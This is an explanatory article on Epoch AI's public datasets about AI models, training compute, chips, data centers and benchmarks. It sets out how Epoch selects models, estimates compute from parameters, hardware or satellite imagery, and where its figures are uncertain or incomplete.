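# Epoch AI's "Data on AI": public datasets on AI models, chips, data centers and benchmark results

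## What is the Data on AI portal, where did it come from, and who uses it?

Data on AI is a web portal of free datasets about the development of artificial intelligence. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, launched it in June 2024 and has added to it since. The datasets cover AI models, the computing power used to train them, the chips and data centers that provide it, models' test scores, and how people use AI. Developers publish only some of these facts, and Epoch estimates many of the rest.

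Epoch AI started in 2021 as a group of volunteers who gathered data on hundreds of machine learning models. They thought the industry had too much hype and too little evidence. According to *Making sense of AI*, the institute's account of its mission and history, they founded the organization after the success of their 2022 paper on training compute.

### Training compute, and why people count it

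To train a machine learning model, a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model does its task well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One addition or multiplication is one FLOP. (The similar abbreviation FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second.) Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. A single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that does about 10^15 operations a second, would have needed about 16,000 years to do that many.

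The count follows a few conventions, which Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* reproduces beside a chart of Epoch's figures. A combined multiply-and-add step counts as two operations. Low-precision and high-precision operations count the same, although chips perform low-precision ones faster. The count includes the main phase of training and any later fine-tuning, but excludes experiments and failed attempts because researchers seldom report them. The omission can be large. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run.

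Progress in machine learning comes from better algorithms, more data and more compute. People track compute partly because it is the easiest of the three to measure. Research on "scaling laws" had also found that models improve in a regular way as they get larger and are trained on more data, both of which take more compute. Another advantage, which has become more important over time, is that outsiders can often work out a model's training compute from clues such as the number of chips and the length of the training run when the developer doesn't disclose it.

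### From a research table to a portal

In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, found from 15 systems that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. The volunteers set out to check this trend on a much larger sample. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 "milestone" systems dated from 1952 to 2022, 121 of which appear in its charts. For each system, the team either counted the operations from the model's design and training procedure, or multiplied the training time by the number and speed of the chips and by an assumed rate of use. They often had little information to work from. According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper, *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), they often assumed chips ran at 10% of their top speed and often had to guess the chip from the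 year of publication.

They found that compute began growing much faster around 2010, when deep learning took off. Before then, it doubled every 21.3 months, close to the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From 2010 to 2022, it doubled every 5.6 months. The early figure is based on only 19 systems, and the later one on 98.

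At the earlier estimate of a 3.4-month doubling time, compute would grow about 200,000-fold over five years, compared with about 1,700-fold at 5.6 months. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier study's small sample and its assumption of a single trend. In late 2015, starting with DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, large companies began to train models with roughly 100 times as much compute as the rest of the field, or more. A trend line drawn from ordinary models in 2012 to these larger models in 2017 is steeper than the trend within either group. The team estimated that compute for the larger models doubled every 9.9 months, but they had only 16 such models, which they had picked by intuition and justified statistically afterward. They said they were not confident in the division between the two groups. The evidence for the faster pace since 2010 is stronger.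 Epoch's more recent estimate for leading language models, growth of about five times a year since 2020, is equivalent to doubling roughly every five months.

The table behind the paper stayed public and kept growing, first in Google Sheets and then, from January 2024, in Airtable, an online database service. Staff, contractors and volunteers could submit models, and a database manager reviewed submissions from outsiders. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* mentions payments for people who spotted missing systems and a drive in late 2023 to add 1,000 more. It also names two early users, Our World in Data and *The Economist*.

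The Data on AI page launched on June 19, 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, with two datasets. One held over 800 notable models, selected for reasons such as record performance, citations or historical importance. The other, Epoch AI announced, held over 180 large-scale models, defined as those trained with at least 10^23 FLOP. In July 2025 Epoch widened its documentation from notable models to every model on record.

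Most of the later additions cover the hardware behind AI models. Epoch AI added a database of over 100 accelerators, the specialized chips that do AI computations, and presented it as a way to track chip speed, price and energy use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025) came with a promise to add its data to the portal. In *GPU Clusters*, Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) later renamed that dataset because it covers many groups of chips that few people would call supercomputers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* added individual data center construction sites, which Epoch AI's staff track through satellite images and permits. Epoch AI says its team vets every data point. It also added separate datasets on benchmark results and AI companies.

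A group of chip datasets followed in 2026. The first, on chip sales, came out on January 8, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* lists earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the media as sources. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides those sales totals among the buyers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies, which makes ownership a poor guide to use, so a separate dataset estimates how much computing power the leading developers use. Another covers the components that go into the chips. The newest, on chip imports, dates from October 27, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarize its main result in *The Epoch Brief*, which is that 72% of the world's AI computing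 power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

Epoch has also begun to collect data on people who use AI. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025) covered 5,660 US adults in November and December 2025. The survey has since changed pollster and some of its wording, and Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) warns that the new wording may affect comparisons between waves. The October 2026 wave is the first of a planned monthly series. Epoch had also released a dataset on ChatGPT use by early October 2026. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, says it is based on metadata from 8.3 million messages.

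The table below combines Epoch AI's download index with the portal's list of datasets, which includes newer ones on ChatGPT and mathematics papers. It also includes dates from Epoch AI's *AI chips* and from individual dataset pages. A dash marks information missing from these sources.

| Dataset | Subject | Size or scope | Main source | Last update or latest data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | Training compute, parameters, training data, hardware, cost | Over 3,700 models | Papers, press releases, news | Near-daily |
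| Benchmarks | Test scores, and the Epoch Capabilities Index that combines them | Over 40 tests | Epoch's own test runs and outside results | November 2026 |
| Machine learning hardware | Speed, energy use and price of AI chips | Over 180 chips | — | November 19, 2026 |
| GPU clusters | Large groups of AI chips | Over 500 clusters | Public reports | September 6, 2025 |
| AI data centers | Power, computing capacity, cost, construction | The largest sites | Satellite images, permits | — |
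| AI companies | Revenue, funding, staff, computing capacity | Leading developers | — | — |
| AI chip sales | Chips sold or delivered | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | Financial reports, company disclosures | November 24, 2026 |
| AI chip owners | Who holds the chips | Major companies and customer groups | Disclosures, analysts' estimates | Data to the end of 2025 |
| AI chip users | Computing power that developers rent or use | Five developers | Epoch's estimates | — |
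| AI chip components | Wafers, packaging and memory | Leading chip designers | Epoch's estimates | — |
| AI chip imports | Where chips end up | National shares since 2022 | Customs and production data | November 12, 2026 |
| Polling on AI usage | How Americans use AI and feel about it | 2,015 adults in the latest wave | Survey with the pollster Ipsos | November 5, 2026 |
| ChatGPT usage | Metadata from chat histories | 5,000 US panelists | Panel of the pollster YouGov | Data to December 2025 |
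| AI use in mathematics papers | Authors' acknowledgments of AI help | Preprints that mention AI | Full texts, read by AI models | — |
| Software vulnerabilities | Number and severity of known security flaws | Since 2020 | Public register of flaws | — |

A separate file covers models trained on biological data, and Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* describes it as updated daily.

### Access and license

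Most of the datasets come as CSV files, which any spreadsheet program can open. Epoch AI adds models on most days and refreshes the main file daily, though its *Database updates* notes that some details are added later. A new model may have no compute figure until someone has worked one out. Epoch AI aims to add major models within two weeks of their release, and it updates citation counts once a month. The benchmark data is also available through a Python library, which keeps the links between models, tests and scores that a flat file loses.

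Epoch updates the data often, so a count holds only for the day of the download. Epoch's pages give the number of models as over 3,200, over 3,500 and, in the copy that Our World in Data retrieved on November 26, 2026, over 3,700. The recommended citation in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) includes the date of access, and saving the file as well helps others check a result.

The data carry a Creative Commons Attribution license (CC BY 4.0). Anyone may use, share and adapt the data, including for commercial products, if they credit the source and authors and say whether they made changes. Our World in Data, for instance, labels its charts as Epoch's data "with major processing" of its own. The license does not cover the benchmark questions and answers, which Epoch AI notes belong to the people who created them.

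### Who uses the data

The heaviest user among well-known publications is probably the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a February 12, 2026 copy of the notable models dataset for its counts of models by country, sector and organization, and for its charts of parameters, training data, training time and training compute. Its charts of chip speed and energy efficiency use Epoch's hardware data. Its figures for the world's total AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, 17.1 million H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it), and the corresponding 29.6 gigawatts of power capacity also come from Epoch. In the same chapter, the number of data centers in each country comes from the data company Cloudscene, and the estimates of carbon emissions from training are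 the AI Index's own.

The AI Index does not provide an independent check on these numbers, because it repeats some of Epoch's estimates. Epoch also lists the AI Index among its partners, and the 2024 edition of the Index included training cost estimates that the two produced together.

Our World in Data, which publishes charts and data on global problems, uses Epoch's models dataset. One of its charts colors each notable model by whether the developer reported the training compute or Epoch estimated it. Our World in Data counts a figure as reported if Epoch names the developer's report as one of its methods, and as an estimate otherwise.

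An academic study of training costs by Cottier and colleagues used only a small part of the dataset. They started with 796 notable models, of which 276 had a compute estimate and a publication date between October 2015 and the end of 2023. They kept the 41 that ranked among the ten largest by training compute at release. From these, they calculated that the cost of training such models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and that the largest training runs would cost over a billion dollars by 2027. All six authors worked at Epoch or Stanford, so they were close to the data they used.

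US Federal Reserve staff have used the GPU clusters dataset in research on trade. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* (2026) adds up the computing capacity of Epoch's listed clusters by region. In January 2020, China had 7.4 quintillion operations per second and the United States had 7.3 quintillion. By July 2025, the United States had 1,401 quintillion, compared with 359 for China and 85 for the European Union. The staff warn that the clusters represent only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity worldwide and that the Chinese figures are a lower bound. They left China out of their chart of planned capacity because they had too little information on its projects.

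The Federal Reserve's charts are good evidence that officials consult Epoch's data, but not that the data shaped a rule, since the research concerns trade and sets no policy. Epoch also counts the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology among its partners and says that the UK government cites its research. Epoch's statements indicate a working relationship, but they don't identify any decision based on a particular figure.

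Rules that single out AI models by their training compute need the same care. The portal lets users compare models with regulatory thresholds, and Epoch points out that some regulatory frameworks use 10^23 FLOP, the line that defines its large-scale models. This overlap is not evidence that regulators took the number from Epoch, or Epoch from regulators. Crediting Epoch with a threshold would require a document from lawmakers or regulators that gives its data as a reason for the choice.

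## How does Epoch choose models and estimate the computing power that trained them?

In late November 2026, the models dataset held 3,731 models. According to Epoch AI's *Records*, Epoch had marked 1,128 as notable and had a training compute figure for 1,429 (38% of all models). Most research using the data looks at notable models that have a compute figure. The results therefore depend on which models Epoch counts as notable and how it estimates compute when a developer hasn't published it.

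### Which models get in

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets loose rules for entry. The model must learn from data, someone must have trained it, and reliable documentation must show that it exists and matters to machine learning. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first learning machines, has no paper of its own but qualifies because other sources confirm that it existed. A theoretical work on the same kind of machine is excluded because it came with no trained model.

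To count as notable, a model needs only one of the following:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater
- more than one million monthly users
- the best performance of its time on a task of real interest
- comparable historical significance
- equal importance in the judgment of Epoch's staff

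The cost threshold rises with the cost of the most expensive model so far. Once that reaches $500 million, for example, a new model must cost at least $5 million to qualify this way. To qualify through record performance, a model normally needs a result on a recognized benchmark, meaning one with 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a peer-reviewed publication. Epoch makes exceptions, as with the weather model GraphCast, which qualified through a comparison with other forecasting models on a weather database. Staff can also add a model that is unusually cheap for its quality, even if it holds no record.

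Some of these rules differ between Epoch's pages. As late as November 2026, the explorer page gave the citation threshold as 1,000, so a paper with 2,000 citations and no other claim to importance would count as notable there but not under the other page's higher threshold.

The definition of a frontier model also varies. In June 2026, Epoch AI defined it as a model in the top 10 by training compute when it was released, and its explorer page gave the same rule in July. By November, both the explorer and the documentation gave the top 5, which suggests that Epoch had changed the rule. Only 138 models are marked as frontier, so the choice between five and ten makes a large difference to any trend calculated from them. The large-scale subset has a fixed threshold of 10^23 FLOP, but some of its 521 models may not have reached it.

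### Three ways to estimate training compute

If the developer reports a model's training compute, Epoch enters that number. If not, Epoch has three main methods for estimating it, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes with worked examples.

Epoch prefers to count the operations, when it has enough detail to do so. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or two operations. Working out how to adjust it takes about four more. The total is therefore:

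training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer trains on the same data several times, Epoch counts each pass. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, Epoch counts only the parameters used. The formula can be quite inaccurate for small models. For the original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, Epoch added up the operations layer by layer and got about 7 × 10^18 FLOP. The formula gives over a third more because it includes parameters that store a representation of each word and require no arithmetic.

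The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other, so large training runs typically reach only 30–50%.

Meta published enough about Llama 2 70B, a language model from July 2023, for Epoch to use both methods. The model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on one pass through 2 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta also reported 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. With a peak speed of about 312 trillion operations per second per chip and an assumed utilization of 40%, the second method gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The two results differ by 9%, and they would match if the chips had run at about 43.5% of peak speed.

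Epoch has a utilization figure for only 63 models, so it must usually assume one. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* lists rates from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA, so a wrong guess within this range could change the compute estimate by a factor of up to 2.3. The number format can matter more, because in Epoch's sample of chips used in 2020 papers, average peak speed was about seven times higher for 16-bit numbers than for 32-bit ones. When a paper omits the format, Epoch guesses it from the year and the type of developer.

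Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, compared the chip time that developers reported with the time implied by Epoch's compute figures. They found a fairly constant utilization of about 27%, a little below Epoch's usual range for large runs. This is a weak check, since Epoch probably derived some of those compute figures from chip time.

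The third method is for models whose developers disclose neither size nor hardware. For each of many benchmarks, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve of score against training compute, using models whose compute is known. To estimate an undisclosed model's compute, it finds the compute that matches the model's score on each curve and combines these estimates with anything it knows about the developer's hardware. To test the curves, it leaves out some scores and checks that the estimates stay reasonable.

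Estimating compute from benchmark scores works only if the models being compared gain about the same ability from the same amount of compute. For leading language models of 2024, Epoch limited the comparison to models at least roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. If a developer has found much better training methods, its model will score well with less compute and Epoch's estimate will be too high.

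Anyone studying how benchmark scores depend on compute has to leave these estimates out, because Epoch produced them by assuming such a relationship and the results would partly reflect that assumption. The same problem affects studies of how much AI progress comes from better methods. Epoch records the method used for each model, so users can filter these estimates out. The list of methods that Our World in Data reproduces also includes cost, which Epoch uses when it knows what a developer spent and works out how much computing that would buy.

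### How wrong the estimates may be

Epoch gives each record a confidence label. Since June 2024, the labels have stood for 90% confidence intervals, so Epoch expects about one true value in ten to fall outside its interval.

| Label | Range, up or down | Usual basis | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | Specific details from a reliable source | A technical paper that gives 30,000 H100 chips for 45 days |
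| Likely | 10 times | A sound method with vaguer or less reliable inputs | MedBERT, whose authors left out the number format, a possible factor of 4 |
| Speculative | About 31 times | A best guess from indirect evidence | GPT-4, from secondhand reports about its hardware and training time |

If Epoch labels an estimate of 10^25 FLOP "Speculative", the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26, nearly a thousandfold span. GPT-4's place on a chart of training compute is therefore much less certain than Llama 2's, although both appear as single dots. Epoch adds a small question mark to Speculative points on its own charts, but the mark can disappear when others redraw the charts.

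One label covers compute, parameters and training data, and it reflects the least certain of the three, which is usually compute. Staff choose the label by considering which inputs they had to assume and how far off each could be, so the intervals are based on judgment.

### The missing figures

Epoch has no compute figure for most models. The table shows how many of the 3,731 models had an entry in selected fields in late November 2026.

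| Field | Models with an entry | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 3,656 | 98% |
| Parameters | 2,377 | 64% |
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
| Type of chip | 1,199 | 32% |
| Number of chips | 860 | 23% |
| Training time | 558 | 15% |
| Training cost | 225 | 6% |
| Utilization | 63 | 2% |

Notable models are better covered. In a copy from February 2025, Morand and colleagues found a compute figure for 451 of 897, or 50%.

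The most serious criticism of the data concerns the other half. In the Our World in Data article *AI leaders say they want transparency*, Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) argue that the public can't tell what is driving AI progress. They divide the causes into compute and better methods, or "know-how". More compute requires chip factories, power plants and grid connections that can take years to build, and governments can restrict access to chips. Know-how doesn't have these limits. Shortages could slow progress if most of the recent gains came from compute, but if they came from know-how, AI could keep improving very quickly and leave governments little time to react. To separate the two, researchers need to know how much compute went into the leading models.

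In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, a summary of the article, Ritchie (2026) writes that Our World in Data's chart omits half the models because they have no training compute estimate, and that most of the omitted models are frontier models. On a timeline of leading models, none had a figure from its developer, and almost all those from the past year lacked even a rough estimate. Companies already have these figures, partly because they need them for regulatory reporting, and could release them immediately. The article concludes that they should be required to do so.

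The article is less fair to the existing estimates. It says they can be off by a factor of 30 or more, but that margin fits the ones Epoch labels Speculative. Of the 451 notable models with a compute figure in February 2025, Epoch had labeled 166 Confident, 77 Likely and 51 Speculative, and had not rated the other 157. Our World in Data's chart also makes disclosure look rarer than it is. For example, the site's rule counts the figure for Llama 2 70B as an estimate because Epoch did the final multiplication, even though Meta published nearly all the inputs.

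Epoch agrees with its critics that developers should disclose training compute. Its researchers argued for this in *Please Report Your Compute*, an opinion piece published in *Communications of the ACM* soon after GPT-4's release in 2023. They found that none of the award-winning papers from three major AI conferences in 2021 stated its training compute unambiguously. They asked researchers to publish a FLOP count and the number format, and asked the makers of machine learning software to build in a tool that counts operations automatically. A shared standard would also help with an objection from a reader of Ritchie's summary, who expected companies to count FLOP differently.

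Epoch also responds to the criticism with confidence labels and notes that explain individual figures, such as the two calculations for Llama 2. These let users judge an estimate but don't help when an estimate is missing.

### The largest training run and the growth rate

The largest training run in this data is the largest that Epoch has been able to estimate, and a bigger one may be missing. If so, the list of frontier models is also wrong, because the missing model would push another out of the top five.

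For the same reason, missing models tend to make growth at the frontier look too slow. Adding a missing model to a list of the five largest can only raise the list's total or leave it unchanged, and most of the gaps are in the past year. The trend across all notable models could be too high or too low, since the missing models may be larger or smaller than the rest.

Not every model with undisclosed training compute is enormous. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) cited a partial disclosure by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took at most 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model, is five times that limit. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

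Errors in the estimates also affect the calculated growth rate. Suppose the estimates for two models released four years apart imply growth of five times a year, or 625-fold in total. If the later estimate could be off by up to a factor of 3 in either direction, the true rate could be from 3.8 to 6.6 times a year. If it could be off by up to a factor of 31, the range is 2.1 to 11.8. With many models, independent errors partly cancel out, but a shared error, such as assuming too low a utilization for all recent models, does not.

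Morand and colleagues think the omissions are unlikely to change their finding that the environmental impact of training has grown exponentially. That is reasonable for a trend that covers more than a decade and many orders of magnitude. Their argument doesn't help much in judging whether growth has slowed in the past year, because data on leading models is sparsest for that period.

### Counting models above regulatory thresholds

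The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many notable models would pass such thresholds. The researchers first projected the size of the largest training run from spending, chip prices and training time. In the median scenario, it grew 4.6 times a year. They then assumed that the other models would be distributed below the largest in roughly the pattern seen since 2010. The median projection was about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure was 61 under less optimistic assumptions about investment and 528 under more optimistic ones.

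These counts depend heavily on which models Epoch includes. In May 2025 it knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 were notable, and 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. Counting only notable models with estimates would have captured about a quarter of the total. Epoch expected the gap to be smaller near the frontier, where high cost alone makes a model notable. But a notable model can still lack a compute estimate, and Ritchie's timeline shows how often the leading models now do.

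Definitions also affect the count. Epoch counted DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 came from further training of V3, but a regulator might count them separately. When an estimate is close to a threshold, it can't establish whether the model has crossed it. For example, an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch labels "Confident" has a range of about 0.7 to 6 × 10^25, which includes the EU's threshold of 10^25.

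### Which models Epoch misses

Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018. Of the 3,545 models in the dataset in June 2026, 1,801 were language models from this period and 536 were vision models. Epoch says coverage is probably worse in specialized areas such as audio. Only 215 models date from before 2010, and Epoch took these mainly from textbooks and reviews without searching systematically. Long-run charts therefore compare a small set of older, well-remembered successes with a much broader sample of recent models.

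To find new models, Epoch runs a weekly automated Google search and follows the news, the leading labs and benchmark results. Less prominent models can take months to appear in the datasets. This process favors models with a paper, a benchmark score and press coverage. It probably also favors work described in English, although Epoch doesn't measure this.

Using a copy of Epoch's data from February 2026, Stanford HAI's AI Index counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The AI Index warns that the dataset is a manual selection, not a census, and that Epoch keeps adding older models, which changes the totals for past years. The index assigns a model to a country if at least one author works at an institution there, so it can count international projects more than once.

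Those changes can be large. For 2024, Fudan University gives the earlier published counts of 40 American and 15 Chinese models. The Next Web (2026) compared the new numbers with these and reported that China's output had doubled and America's had grown. But according to the AI Index, output fell in 2025 in all major regions. Both reports can be true only if the 2024 counts have since risen above 50 for the United States and above 30 for China. The original Chinese count was therefore less than half the current one, while the American count was much closer. Later additions or changes in how Epoch applied its rules could explain this. The first count for a recent year is a poor basis for comparing the two countries, and the 2025 figures may well rise too.

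The same delay affects the split between companies and universities. The AI Index found 87 notable models from industry in 2025 and one from academia. An expensive commercial model counts as notable on the day of its release, but a university's model may need years to collect enough citations. The academic count for 2025 will therefore probably grow.

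## How does Epoch measure chips, clusters and data centers?

A company can keep a model's training compute secret, but hiding the hardware is harder. Buying chips, housing them, and supplying power and cooling leaves evidence in financial accounts, permits and satellite images. Epoch uses this evidence in several datasets. Some count chips and others count the sites that house them, and their results can differ widely.

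### A common unit for chips

To add up chips of different kinds, Epoch converts them to H100-equivalents (H100e), using speeds from its hardware dataset. It compares their peak speeds with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI:

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

The last number is the speed of one H100. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that speed, for uses where the chip can skip some of the arithmetic. Most uses don't allow this, so Epoch AI halves the figure. By this measure, Nvidia's older A100 counts as 0.32 H100e, Amazon's Trainium2 as 0.67, Google's TPU v7 as 2.3 and Nvidia's B200 as 2.5. For chips without an 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed.

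Peak speed doesn't account for memory or communication between chips, which also affect how well a chip runs a finished model. In November 2026, Epoch introduced an Inference Performance Index that includes them. Epoch found that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### From satellite images to computing capacity

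In its data centers dataset, Epoch counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other, usually within 10 km, and share a hardware owner or operator. Epoch's staff find sites through news, company announcements, social media and other databases. For example, they learned from *The New York Times* that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi. They searched images of Madison County for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

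Free, low-resolution satellite images show when builders clear land and put on roofs. Epoch's staff buy sharper images, with pixels of 30 cm or less, to count the fans on cooling equipment. They also look for permits. Data centers usually need an air quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application often gives the generators' number and size. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but at the largest sites it is increasingly likely to be much lower. Company statements sometimes give the number of chips or the power capacity.

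When nobody has published the power capacity, Epoch estimates it from the cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

A building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch's model estimates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW) from these features. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By an industry convention, three gallons a minute correspond to 4,396 watts of cooling, so the permit implies 211.7 MW, within 1% of the model's result.

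The towers also remove heat from power supplies and lighting, so Epoch divides cooling capacity by an overhead factor to estimate IT power. Cooling capacity falls between IT power and the power of the whole facility. For large cloud companies such as Google, Epoch usually assumes that the whole facility draws 1.2 times as much power as the IT equipment. The Omaha building's IT power would then be between about 175 and 210 MW.

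The next step is to work out the number of chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead)

The overhead covers the rest of the server and other computing equipment. Epoch uses 1.74 for many chips, a figure it takes from the specifications of an Nvidia B200 system. If it doesn't know which chips a site contains, it assumes they are the types the owner was acquiring about three months earlier. The table applies the formula to an imaginary site with 100 MW of IT power.

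| Chip | Power per chip, with overhead | Number of chips | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium2 | 870 W | 115,000 | 77,000 H100e |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,088 W | 48,000 | 121,000 H100e |
| Google TPU v7 | 1,670 W | 60,000 | 140,000 H100e |

The choice of chip changes the result by a factor of 1.8, which is also why the site with the most power doesn't have the most computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's New Carlisle data center in Indiana has 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100e, while Colossus 2 in Memphis has 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100e.

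Epoch estimates a site's cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. At that rate, the 100 MW site would cost $3.8 billion, whichever chips it used. Because Epoch applies the same rate to every site, its cost figures can't show whether data centers are getting cheaper. Epoch used $44 billion per gigawatt when the dataset launched, so a site's estimated cost may have fallen only because the rate changed.

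### Errors and gaps in the data center estimates

Epoch AI states that 80% of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the 100 MW site, that range is 71 to 140 MW. If the site used B200 chips, its capacity would be between 86,000 and 169,000 H100e. A wrong guess about the chips would add to the error.

Judging by manufacturers' specifications, the cooling model could be off by a factor of two. Its results have fallen between 77% and 118% of the reference values Epoch found, but Epoch also used those values to adjust the model, which makes the close match weaker evidence of accuracy. Sites with several sources offer a better check. At OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, six estimates of facility power per building ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

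Epoch made a larger error with Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin. Its staff mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 gigawatts (GW). They noticed the mistake because that figure was implausibly high for a building of that size, but a smaller error of the same kind might go unnoticed. The model doesn't work on some standard Amazon buildings because they have no obvious external cooling equipment.

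The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published method does not explain in detail how to analyze the images. Its author had worked on Epoch's project as a research fellow. Epoch's current documentation partly fills this gap with annotated images and advice to look for external cooling, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory. But its identification of the cooling type at Abilene relies on Epoch's "prior knowledge" of such equipment, and the Fairwater error shows how much that step matters. The Federation's report is more specific, describing cooling towers as clusters with large circular fan openings and air-cooled chillers as box-shaped units with grids of smaller fans.

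Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. Epoch's results at Omaha and Abilene suggest that they were too pessimistic about power, but they were right about chip types, which Epoch has to infer from other sources.

At its launch in November 2025, the dataset had 13 US sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch put the share at 46% on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The dataset now has 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW. Many sites below 100 MW are probably missing, and Epoch accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States to improve geographic balance. The list is therefore unsuitable for calculating each country's share.

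Anyone adding up the figures should also check for duplicates. A table Epoch AI published with an analysis of the largest sites contains an entry named "TEST for cooling quantities" that repeats Omaha's figures exactly.

### GPU clusters

The GPU clusters dataset relies mainly on public statements and media reports, and covers a longer period. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the paper behind it, describes about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. To qualify, a system had to be on one campus and, when it began operating, have at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time.

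The researchers calculated growth rates from 57 systems that had ranked among the world's top ten. Their performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Hardware costs and power needs roughly doubled each year. Across the whole dataset, companies' share of performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

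The paper put coverage at 10–20% in March 2025. Coverage was higher for leading systems, with about half of those used for the 25 largest training runs in Epoch's models dataset included. The growth rate for leading systems is therefore more reliable than the shares of companies or countries. Google's chips are a known gap because the company says little about where it installs them. Epoch also anonymizes its Chinese entries, which makes them hard for outsiders to check.

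The paper promised regular updates, but they appear to have stopped. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* dates the last update to March 13, 2026, while the download index gives September 6, 2025. This dataset is still useful for history, but the data centers dataset is a better source on recent sites.

### Counting chips through company accounts

Chip companies rarely publish the number of AI chips they sell. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, describe how Epoch estimates it for each company:

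- **Nvidia:** Epoch divides the company's revenue from data center computing among its chip models, then divides each part by an estimated price.
- **AMD:** The method is similar, but Epoch must first separate AI chips from other data center products. It starts from AMD's statement that AI chips brought in over $5 billion in 2024.
- **Google:** Epoch estimates what Google pays Broadcom, which supplies its chips. It estimates the price per chip from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin.
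- **Amazon:** Two data centers that serve Anthropic hold about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. Epoch assumes that this is about half the total.
- **Huawei:** Epoch combines outside estimates, which for 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips.

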